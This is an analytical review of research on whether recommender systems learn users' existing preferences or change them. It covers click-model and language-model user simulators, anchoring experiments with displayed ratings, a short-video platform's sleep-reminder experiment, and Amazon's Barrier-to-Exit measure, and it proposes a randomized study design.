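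A model trained on logs uses data instead of the researcher's guess, but it can make differences between people look like changes within one person. Suppose half of a service's users are poker fans who click 60% of poker videos, the other half click 10%, and nobody's taste ever changes. On average, users click 35% of the poker videos they see. But among people who have just clicked one, six out of seven are fans, so they click the next one 53% of the time. A network trained on this log, with no other information about the users, will correctly predict 35% before a click and 53% after it.

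This is correct as a prediction. But in a simulation the network takes the place of the user, so the simulated user's own chance of clicking poker rises from 35% to 53%, and a before-and-after measure records a shift that no real user experienced. Some of the preference shift in Zhu and colleagues' game shop, where simulated purchases feed back into the network, could have arisen this way. The network also has other information about each user, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

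The assumptions behind a language-model agent are the hardest to inspect, because they are spread across the model's training text, its instructions and the design of its memory.

### An item the log never showed alone

Learned click models have a weakness in this benchmark because they learn from lists, but the researchers use them to predict clicks on an item shown by itself. If the log contains no items shown alone, the prediction is an extrapolation.

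Imagine a service that always shows videos in pairs, with the following click rates.

| Video | Beside a dull cooking video | Beside a good cooking video | Beside the poker video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 40% | 20% | – |
| Good cooking | 35% | – | 35% |

Two models could reproduce these figures exactly and still imply different favorites for the user. If one model treats an empty space like an average neighbor, it predicts a 30% chance of a click on poker shown alone and 35% for good cooking. If the other treats an empty space like the dull video, it predicts 40% for poker and 35% for good cooking. A recommender that gets more clicks on poker would lower the favorite click-through ratio (FCTR) under the first model and raise it under the second. In a neural network, the treatment of the empty space depends on the network's design and on accidents of training, rather than on anyone's deliberate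 choice.

The problem is milder in Zhu and colleagues' web-search simulation, where the network treats a document shown alone as the first result on a page. Every page in the log had a first result, but search engines are designed to put the best document first, so the log probably has few examples of a poor one in that position. The benchmark requires a prediction for each of a user's ten candidates in that position. The game shop always displayed nine items, so no page in its log resembles an item shown alone, and every initial preference in that simulation is an extrapolation. A platform could collect the missing data by occasionally showing people a single item, as a phone notification does.

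Errors in the network can also make manipulation look easier than it is. The click-maximizing strategy in the web-search simulation will tend to pick result orders for which the network overestimates clicks. Nobody can detect these errors from within the simulation, because the network's predictions count as the truth there. The benchmark therefore shows how much a recommender can change the network's predictions, and people might respond less to the same lists.

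Another problem is that many public datasets omit the lists of items from which users chose. To train simulated users, *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt these lists by mixing each chosen item with others drawn at random or by standard recommendation methods. A model can learn from the rebuilt lists what kinds of items a person likes, but not how neighboring items affected her choice, because she never saw those neighbors.

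### Agents that come to like what they see

*SimUSER* builds each simulated user from a real person's rating history. A language model writes five possible descriptions of that person's age, occupation and personality, and the program keeps the one that best fits the history. The simulated user then browses pages of four movies, chooses some to watch, rates them and stores the ratings in a memory that it uses for later decisions.

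In one *SimUSER* experiment, agents were shown only action and horror movies. By page 50, each agent had seen 200 of them, and the agents tended to rate those genres higher than before. The paper presents this as a reproduction of the exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer what they have encountered repeatedly. But the experiment had no human participants for comparison and no control group of agents that saw an ordinary mix of movies.

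The ratings may have risen because the agents respond to repetition as people do, or because the language model had learned from its training text that people come to like what they keep watching, and produced ratings to match. That text probably includes descriptions of the exposure effect and reviews by people who became fans of a genre.

A more mechanical explanation is the agent's memory. Before an agent rates a movie, the program retrieves a few relevant memories and some similar movies. After 50 pages, most of the agent's recent memories of browsing are about action and horror movies that it chose and rated. Many of those ratings are probably good because language models tend to judge favorably, a bias that *SimUSER* tries to offset by giving each agent a level of pickiness. So when the agent rates another action movie, its prompt contains several notes about action movies it liked.

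Researchers could test the mechanical explanation by keeping the record of what each agent saw but making the stored ratings neutral. If the rise disappeared, the agents would have been following their own earlier ratings, with no separate effect of exposure. Researchers could also ask the language model to predict how a person's ratings would change after 200 action and horror movies, which would show whether the agents merely match its prediction. Only a comparison with people could show that either result is realistic, because someone who had watched that many might well be tired of them.

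### Agents told to escape a filter bubble

A filter bubble forms when a recommender keeps showing someone more of what they already like. Feng, Xu and colleagues used language-model agents to measure how easily users can escape one (*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, 2025). They built 200 agents from the histories of real users and ran each simulation twice, for eight rounds each time. In one run, they instructed the agents to watch some items outside their tastes, and in the other, to rely on the recommender. They retrained the recommender on the agents' choices after every round.

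Their score, Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), compares the number of categories that appear in the two groups' recommendations:

BEP = average over rounds of (total categories shown to explorers / total categories shown to followers).

A low BEP means that exploring makes little difference to what a user sees. On movie data, TiCoSeRec, which uses the order and timing of past choices, scored 1.24, compared with 1.35 for random recommendations. Across the systems that Feng and colleagues tested on movies and books, more accurate recommenders tended to have a lower BEP. Those that use the order of a person's choices were generally more accurate and had a lower BEP.

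Random recommendations scored 1.35, meaning that explorers saw about 35% more categories than followers did. A random recommender ignores what people click, so adventurous clicking can't have changed what it showed. But the explorers had the highest activity setting and the followers the lowest, so the explorers probably looked through more pages and saw more categories that way. If so, BEP partly measures how much the agents browsed.

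The score also depends on how strongly the instructions differentiate the two groups. When Feng and colleagues used milder instructions, BEP fell from 1.35 to 1.20 for random recommendations and from 1.24 to 1.05 for TiCoSeRec. Random recommendations still scored higher, but TiCoSeRec now gave explorers only 5% more categories, down from 24%.

Feng and colleagues also replaced part of each list with random items. BEP fell to its lowest point when about 30% of the items were random and did not return to its original level until about 70% were. They conclude that a little randomness does not help people escape. But BEP is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone's recommendations become more varied. Suppose followers see six categories and explorers see nine, for a BEP of 1.5. If random items add two categories for each group, BEP drops to 11/8, or about 1.38.

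Feng and colleagues tested whether their agents' preferences matched those of the real users they were built from. The explorers and the followers had opposite instructions, but both were 68% accurate, so the test can't show whether either group behaves like a real person trying to escape a bubble.

The agents also rated items too generously. They gave one star in 0.1% of their ratings, compared with 5.6% for real users, and four or five stars in 78%, compared with 58%. Users who are almost never disappointed have less reason to turn against a recommender.

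### Simulated shoppers over two years

Other recent simulations use hand-written rules to study feedback loops over a longer period. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people. They simulated 24 months of further purchases and retrained the recommender every month. For each purchase, the simulated shopper picks from the recommender's top 20 items with probability η, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of candidates, with

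P(item *i*) ∝ e^(V_i / τ),

V_i = c + G · log(1 + s_i) + λ / (1 + s_i) + noise.

Here s_i is the item's popularity, c is the shopper's average number of purchases per item, G measures how uneven her past purchases are, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and τ controls how random her choices are.

Since c is the same for every item, it doesn't affect which one she chooses. The rest of the formula depends on popularity and chance, so nothing in it represents a taste for coffee over tea. Her own tastes enter only through the candidates. Of these, 40% come from the items she has bought most, 40% are generally popular, and 20% are items she has never bought.

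Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a shopper has bought every item in her history equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. Shoppers who always followed the recommender had an average coefficient 11% to 35% lower than shoppers who never did, depending on the algorithm, so their purchases were more even on average. At the same time, most algorithms concentrated total sales on fewer items. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by 110% under the LightGCN algorithm and fell by 33% under NeuMF.

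The following year, largely the same team reached a different conclusion about individuals. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same choice rule with eight recommenders to Amazon purchases and to listening records from the music service Last.fm. Shoppers and listeners who followed the recommender more often still tended to end up with more even consumption, although the effect on Amazon was now mild and some algorithms briefly reversed it. But when the researchers held constant how often people followed the recommender and tracked them over time, individual consumption became less even at every rate, and the paper calls the earlier gain in diversity illusory.

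However, a trend over time does not show what the recommender caused. The adoption rates tested include zero, where the recommender influences no one's choices. If consumption also becomes less even at that rate, as the paper's description implies, the recommender can't be responsible for the whole decline in evenness. Comparing results across adoption rates is a better guide to its effect, and by that measure it generally made individual consumption more even.

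Part of the decline may come from the measure. Someone who has bought three products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If she then buys coffee eight more times, her counts are 9, 1 and 1, and the coefficient is 0.48. Ordinary repeat purchases could therefore raise the coefficient over two years. It is also a poor measure of variety, because it includes only items the person has already bought. A shopper who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as one who buys a hundred different products once each.

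The different results for Amazon also show how much modeling choices matter. The effect on individuals was large in the 2025 simulation but small in the later one. Both used the same formula and data from the same source, but the later one included fewer shoppers, tested a different set of algorithms and kept more past data when retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that changing the rule simulated users follow when choosing can significantly alter predictions about diversity.

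The 2025 paper compares its results with a field experiment in online retail, which also found more diversity for individuals and less diversity overall. This agreement supports the direction of the effect, but not its size or how it develops over two years. The paper calls for validation against long-term data from real shoppers, and notes that the choice rule leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

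### What the comparisons with people checked

The language-model simulators have faced more direct tests against human data.

| Simulator | Property checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SimUSER* | Which of 20 movies the person had rated, when half were hers | 79% accurate |
| *SimUSER* | The person's star ratings of movies | Typical error of 0.5 stars |
| *SimUSER* | Pages visited in 55 A/B tests of food recommendations | Closer to the real results than two other agent simulators |
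| Wei and colleagues | Which of five news articles the person clicked, from lists she really saw | At best 34.8% accurate (guessing gives 20%) |
| Wei and colleagues | Which of five items the person chose, from rebuilt lists | At best 55.0% accurate overall |

Predicting what a person chose from a list they actually saw appears to be much harder than identifying their choice in a reconstructed list. Differences between the datasets may explain some of the gap, but a real news service has also already filtered out most articles that a reader would obviously ignore. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, from November 2025, scored highest on real lists, just ahead of the 34.0% scored by a much smaller model that Wei and colleagues had trained on user feedback. Newer language models may do better.

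The way Wei and colleagues cleaned their training data could also hide the behavior that matters for manipulation. They had language models generate ten possible explanations of each choice, all ending in a predicted choice. They discarded a case as probable noise if none of the ten predictions matched what the person had done. Some of those cases may have been accidental clicks, but others could have been impulsive choices or responses to the layout of a list. Their simulated users also have to choose something from every list, so they can't lose interest and leave.

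A simulator can be useful to developers without being realistic. When Wei and colleagues retrained recommenders on simulated feedback, the recommenders got better at predicting real choices. On movie data, one recommender's top ten contained 10.0% of the relevant items after retraining with the improved simulator, up from 8.8%. Feedback from the original, untrained language model also raised the figure, to 9.5%, even though that model had picked the right movie from five only 23% of the time.

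Bonin and colleagues used a language model as a simulated judge, giving it a user's history and two complete lists of recommendations and asking which list suited her better. They validated the judge by comparing its answers with a score that combined past interactions with measures such as novelty and diversity, and by checking its answers for consistency. For example, a judge that prefers list A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Real people are not always consistent, and manipulative lists may work by exploiting their inconsistencies, so a perfectly consistent judge could be a poor stand-in for them. Bonin and colleagues propose using such judges only to choose which recommenders to test live.

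The A/B tests in the *SimUSER* evaluation come closest to what a study of influence needs, because real people used different versions of a recommender. A simulator that predicts which version gets more page views captures something about how recommenders affect behavior. But page views are as ambiguous as clicks, so a simulator could predict all of those results and still be wrong about whether people's tastes had changed.

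None of these comparisons measured how preferences change. To do that, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two recommenders for several weeks and measure their responses to the same set of isolated items before and after. The simulator would receive only the first measurements and the lists each group saw, and would have to predict how far the two groups' preferences had moved apart.

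## What has been measured on real people?

The film recommender MovieLens shows users how many stars it predicts they will give each film. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues altered some of these predictions and recorded how users then rated the films.

In one experiment, users rated films that they had rated before. When the screen showed no prediction, they were generally consistent with their earlier ratings. When it showed a prediction one point above or below their old rating, they tended to move toward it. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. In another experiment, users rating films for the first time also tended to rate toward the prediction, whether or not it was skewed. But users were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate, so a company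 that inflated its predictions might lose people's trust.

People in the re-rating experiment were remembering films they might have seen years earlier. The prediction may have filled a gap in their memory without changing how much they liked anything. To avoid this problem, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people to rate things they had just watched or read for the first time (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011).

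### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Three laboratory studies tested whether seeing a system's predicted rating changes the rating people give. In the first, 206 people watched the same little-known sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had set it at 1.5 or 4.5. In the second, 197 people watched a show that a working recommender had chosen for them. Some saw its real prediction, and others saw that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers shifted the displayed predictions by up to 1.5 points in either direction.

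The table compares the highest and lowest displayed ratings in each study, which were always three points apart. For the sitcom, it includes only people who saw the rating before the episode and were given no reason to doubt the system.

| Item | People compared | Difference in the ratings they gave | Difference per displayed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom episode | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Recommended TV show | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
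| Jokes | 61 (each saw both) | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The differences for the sitcom and the recommended show were 0.71 and 0.53 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium to large. With jokes, the effect grew steadily with the size of the shift, but it varied widely between people. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed number.

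Adomavicius and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. They also tested whether the effect depends on how much people trust the number. They told some sitcom viewers that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Among these viewers, the high and low groups differed by only 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant.

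The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), likewise concludes that anchoring depends on how reliable the system seems. The 2011 figures support this only weakly. The difference was 0.45 points smaller with the tentative wording, with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could explain the reduction. The reported effect size for the tentative wording, 0.16 standard deviations, also looks too low, because the published averages imply about 0.27.

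### Is a changed rating a changed preference?

Suppose Ines watches a sitcom, sees that the system expected her to give it 4.5 stars, and gives it 3.5 when she would otherwise have given it 3. Seeing the prediction may have made her enjoy the sitcom more, or she may have enjoyed it the same amount and been unsure how to express that in stars.

The timing of the display helps distinguish these possibilities. The system's rating had about the same effect on sitcom viewers who saw it before the episode as on those who saw it afterward. A rating shown afterward can't have made the episode more enjoyable to watch. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the rating probably influences people while they are deciding on their answer.

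The effect could still be harmful. Many psychologists believe people construct their preferences as they answer. If so, the changed answer may be the only preference Ines has at that moment, and she may later remember the show as one she liked. These studies measured people's ratings right after they had watched the show or read the joke, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. To find out, researchers would have to ask her again a month later with no number on the screen, or offer her another episode.

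The same researchers later studied how much people will pay, and published their findings in 2018 as *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk about this work, reports that displayed recommendations significantly affect willingness to pay. Loose use of a rating scale is a less plausible explanation for a change in what people offer to pay than for a change in ratings. But a higher offer could still reflect a changed belief about the item rather than a changed taste, because someone who knows little about an item can reasonably offer more for it if a system with data on her tastes predicts that she will like it.

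Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts that Ines will give a joke 4 stars when she would have given it 3. If she moves toward the prediction by 0.35 points, as people did on average in the joke study, she gives it 3.35. The system's measured error falls from 1 point to 0.65, although it has learned nothing about her. If it then trains on that rating, it will overestimate how much she likes similar jokes.

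*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting this bias afterward with an algorithm works poorly, probably because anchoring affects different users and items differently. Designing the rating screen to avoid swaying people works better. A study of preference change should therefore collect ratings without showing people the system's predictions.

All of these experiments changed a number that people could see. Many feeds show no such number and influence people through what they select and how they order it. The laboratory results therefore show that a recommender can move people's stated opinions, but they provide little evidence about the effects of lists, which Zhu and colleagues simulated.

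### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, examines an experiment that changed what people saw in a working feed. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

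From April 29 to May 6, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When a user in this group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the ranking scores of the reminder videos until it had shown that user one. Everyone else got the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

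Those averages include many people who never saw a reminder. One appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. If the boost affected only the people who saw a reminder because of it, it raised their late-night use by about 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under 30 seconds in a feed that shows a typical user about 400 videos a day.

The random assignment is good evidence that the boost caused the increase. People who never opened the app at night could not have received the boost, and their total use did not differ between the groups. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, also stayed the same.

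Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to a change in the recommender. They think that ordinary clicks had provided too little evidence to correct its underestimate of some users' interest in celebrity videos, and that the reminders corrected it. On this account, the increase lasted because the recommender now estimated users' existing tastes more accurately.

### Did the feed change, or the users?

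To separate the two, Luo and colleagues divide what people watch into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

How many videos people are recommended depends largely on the system, while the share they play depends on how they respond. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group was recommended 6.8% more gaming videos than the control group and played 8.8% more. The share of recommended gaming videos that they played was therefore about 1.9% higher than in the control group, and more than three-quarters of the increase in gaming videos played came from the system recommending more of them.

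Someone looking only at the number of videos played might have concluded that these users had developed a taste for games. Even the division above does not fully separate the system's effect from the user's, because the feed also supplies more videos when people keep scrolling.

The changes in the feed's content fit the explanation. Categories that had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain a larger share of recommendations. In the weeks after the campaign, games gained 3.9% relative to their usual share and anime gained 2.5%, while books lost 2.4%.

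The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, with no clear link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system got better at picking videos within each category. That is plausible, but the users could also have become more willing to watch whatever appeared. We can't rule this out from the logs, because the two groups no longer received the same videos.

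Other evidence for the explanation is weaker. If the system learned from the reminders, it should have learned most about people whose interest in celebrities was hardest to predict. The estimated effect on the share of celebrity videos in the feed was largest among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but it did not differ significantly from the effect among those who had seen the most.

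A change in people's schedules could explain some of the same results. The ranking model takes the time of day into account. If it shows more games and anime at night, people who stay up later will see more of both, even if the system's estimate of their tastes has not changed. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because they would expect habit to repeat old viewing patterns. But a new habit of opening the app after 1 a.m. would change what people see, and it would fit the finding that late-night use stayed higher after the difference in total use had disappeared.

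The experiment shows that a brief change to a feed can alter people's behavior for weeks, but not whether their tastes changed. Luo and colleagues recommend combining such experiments with surveys or measures of well-being.

### Has Amazon made it harder to change?

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Jonathan Rystrøm tested a different concern, that companies profit from predictable customers and so have a reason to make it harder for those customers to change. He used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of how much a user must do to signal that she has lost interest in a category.

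The measure starts from a reader's revealed preference for a category, such as thrillers, during a given period:

c = m_1 r_1 + m_2 r_2 + … + m_n r_n.

Here r_j is the number of stars she gave book *j*, and m_j, between 0 and 1, is how closely that book belongs to the category. Rystrøm then calculates thresholds two standard deviations above and below the average of her recent scores. When her score falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores in between.

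Suppose Ines's thresholds for thrillers stay at 8 and 2, and her scores over five periods are 9, 5, 4, 6 and 1. Her Barrier-to-Exit is 5 + 4 + 6 = 15. If she had gone straight from 9 to 1, the measure would not have recorded a change.

Rystrøm started with about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Barrier-to-Exit can be calculated only for users with many ratings and a recorded loss of interest, which left about 51,000 of roughly 15 million users. He fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between users and between categories, and for how many ratings each person had made. Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years.

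This trend in the ratings people gave as they left a category does not show that Amazon changed anyone's preferences. Ines may have lost interest in thrillers long before her ratings showed it, or she may have wanted to leave the category and not been influenced by the recommendations. The data do not include Amazon's recommendations or a comparison group of readers who used a different recommender.

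The trend could also have other causes. Barrier-to-Exit adds up stars, so it rises if people rate more generously. A 5% increase in every rating would raise it by 5%, even if the recommender stayed the same. The early years also had few observations, so the size of the long-term increase depends heavily on a small number of people.

The measure also leaves out the readers who matter most. If the recommender kept someone reading thrillers, she would never fall below the lower threshold and so would not be in the sample. The measure does not record people who develop a new interest either, because it counts only movement from high to low. Rystrøm acknowledges that ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's system uses and that he did not find a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

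Even a trend in what people see can be misleading without a comparison. Rystrøm describes a MovieLens study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that the content users encountered became slightly less diverse over time. The decline was smaller among people who followed the recommendations than among those who did not. If the researchers had looked only at the followers, they might have blamed the recommender for the decline. But the comparison doesn't settle what the recommender did either, because people who follow recommendations may differ from those who ignore them.

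### Asking people about their opinions

Some of the best evidence that does not rely on clicks comes from experiments on political opinion. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reviews several experiments with mixed results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and found no measurable change in their attitudes. In a field experiment, Levy (2021) found that news exposure shaped by an algorithm affected how people felt about the opposing political side.

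In the Facebook experiment, researchers changed people's feeds, measured their political attitudes directly, and detected no effect. This is evidence against the idea that any change in what people see quickly changes what they think. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people hear about politics from many sources besides Facebook. They may have weaker opinions about poker videos and may see such videos only in a feed, so the result is weak evidence about how easily entertainment tastes change.

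Li and Gao also cite Milli and colleagues (2025), who found that X's ranking amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. People's engagement can therefore differ from their stated wishes, but the finding does not show that the ranking changed those wishes. People might click on an angry post for the same reasons they would have before joining X.

From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked users on its homepage how they thought they would rate films they had not seen. GroupLens' *ml belief 2024 README* (2024) describes the resulting public dataset, which includes these expectations along with users' ratings and the recommendations they received. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) explains that such data can help researchers understand how people choose and how recommendations affect them. It also cites a MovieLens field experiment by Aridor and colleagues (2023), which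 found that recommendations had a causal effect on users.

These expectations are closer to an initial preference than a click is, because a user can report one without choosing the film from a list. They may still be wrong. If Ines expects to give a poker documentary 2 stars but gives it 4 after watching it, researchers would learn more about whether her taste changed by also asking her about other poker films, before and after, and by randomizing who receives the recommendation.

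### An experiment that could tell learning from shifting

No single study above combines everything needed to tell whether a recommender has learned people's preferences or changed them. The laboratory studies controlled what people saw but did not follow them over time. The sleep-reminder experiment followed them for eight weeks but did not ask about their tastes. A decisive experiment would combine these strengths:

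1. Before the experiment, researchers show each participant a random sample of items one at a time, outside the feed and with no predicted rating. Participants say how much they would like to watch each item, and the recommender never receives the answers.
2. The platform randomly assigns participants to the existing recommender or the new one for several weeks. A third group could receive a feed that the researchers use as an estimate of natural change.
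3. Researchers repeat the measurement with a comparable sample of items when the exposure ends.
4. Every participant then receives the same feed, chosen without using anything the system learned during the experiment.
5. Researchers measure preferences again after about two months.

If the new recommender gets more clicks, the later measurements would help explain the gain. The next table shows how, comparing people who had the new recommender with those who kept the old one.

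| Explanation | Preferences when exposure ends | Preferences two months later | Where the extra clicks went |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned existing preferences | No difference | No difference | Mostly to initial favorites |
| It arranged lists to sway choices | No difference | No difference | Mostly to other items |
| It changed preferences briefly | Different | No difference | To the newly preferred items |
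| It changed preferences lastingly | Different | Different | To the newly preferred items |

Real results could combine these patterns, and participants might welcome a lasting difference. To find out whether they do, researchers could ask them at the start which interests they would like to develop or lose, and at the end whether they welcomed the changes.

The main confound in the sleep-reminder experiment was that the two groups kept receiving different videos after the campaign. Putting everyone on the same feed prevents this. Giving each group its own copy of the model would also keep one group's data from affecting which videos the other group sees.

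The experiment must keep measuring people who stop using the app. Suppose the new recommender makes half its users love poker and drives the other half away. A survey of only the remaining users would show a large rise in interest in poker, even if the others' interest had not changed. Asking about a subject may also make people think about it more, so a separate group could skip the opening questions.

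The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. With two equal groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. This assumes the usual 5% significance level. An effect as large as 0.71, which Adomavicius and colleagues found for the sitcom, requires about 31 people in each group. The sleep reminders changed total use by only 0.02 standard deviations, and an effect that small would require about 38,000. Measuring each person beforehand helps. If the first and last measurements have a correlation of 0.7, the researchers need only about half as many people.

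### Who has the access to run it?

A large platform could run this experiment with its existing A/B testing tools. It controls the feed, can reach enough people, and knows what it showed each of them. But it may not want to publish evidence that its product changes people's tastes. Rystrøm suggests that companies could audit their own systems if someone else can verify the results. For a study of influence, outside researchers could also choose the questions and publish the plan in advance.

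Researchers at MovieLens can change its recommendations and ask people about their expectations, and they have a record of publishing the results. This makes it a good place to refine the method. But MovieLens is noncommercial, so a reassuring result there would be weak evidence about Amazon or TikTok.

Outsiders can also set up fake accounts and record what a platform recommends to them. Rystrøm mentions this as a way to test whole systems without relying on users' ratings. For example, an account could click on thrillers for a month and then only on cookbooks, to test whether the system makes it hard to leave a category. But a fake account has no preferences, so it can't show whether a person's tastes would change. To study people, researchers can recruit volunteers and reorder their feeds with a browser extension. This doesn't work easily in phone apps, and researchers can only rearrange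 what the platform has already sent.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users there. A national regulator reviews the application and passes the request to the company. The company can ask for changes if, for example, it believes providing the data would expose trade secrets.

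This could fill some of the gaps in Rystrøm's study, because the law covers Amazon's store. He wrote that only Amazon had the full data behind its recommendations. Researchers could now ask for records of what the company showed its customers, including the results of A/B tests it has already run. They would first have to persuade the regulator that a change in customers' tastes is relevant to one of the systemic risks named in the law, such as harm to fundamental rights or to people's well-being.

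The law gives researchers a right to request data, but it does not require a platform to assign people to a new recommender for them or to ask users what they would like to watch. Existing logs don't contain users' answers to that question unless the platform has already asked it. Researchers could collect part of what they need by recruiting volunteers, surveying them repeatedly, and combining their answers with the viewing records that EU residents can obtain about themselves under data protection law. They would also have random assignment if the platform happened to be running an A/B test at the time and disclosed who was in each group. Otherwise they would need the company's cooperation to get it.
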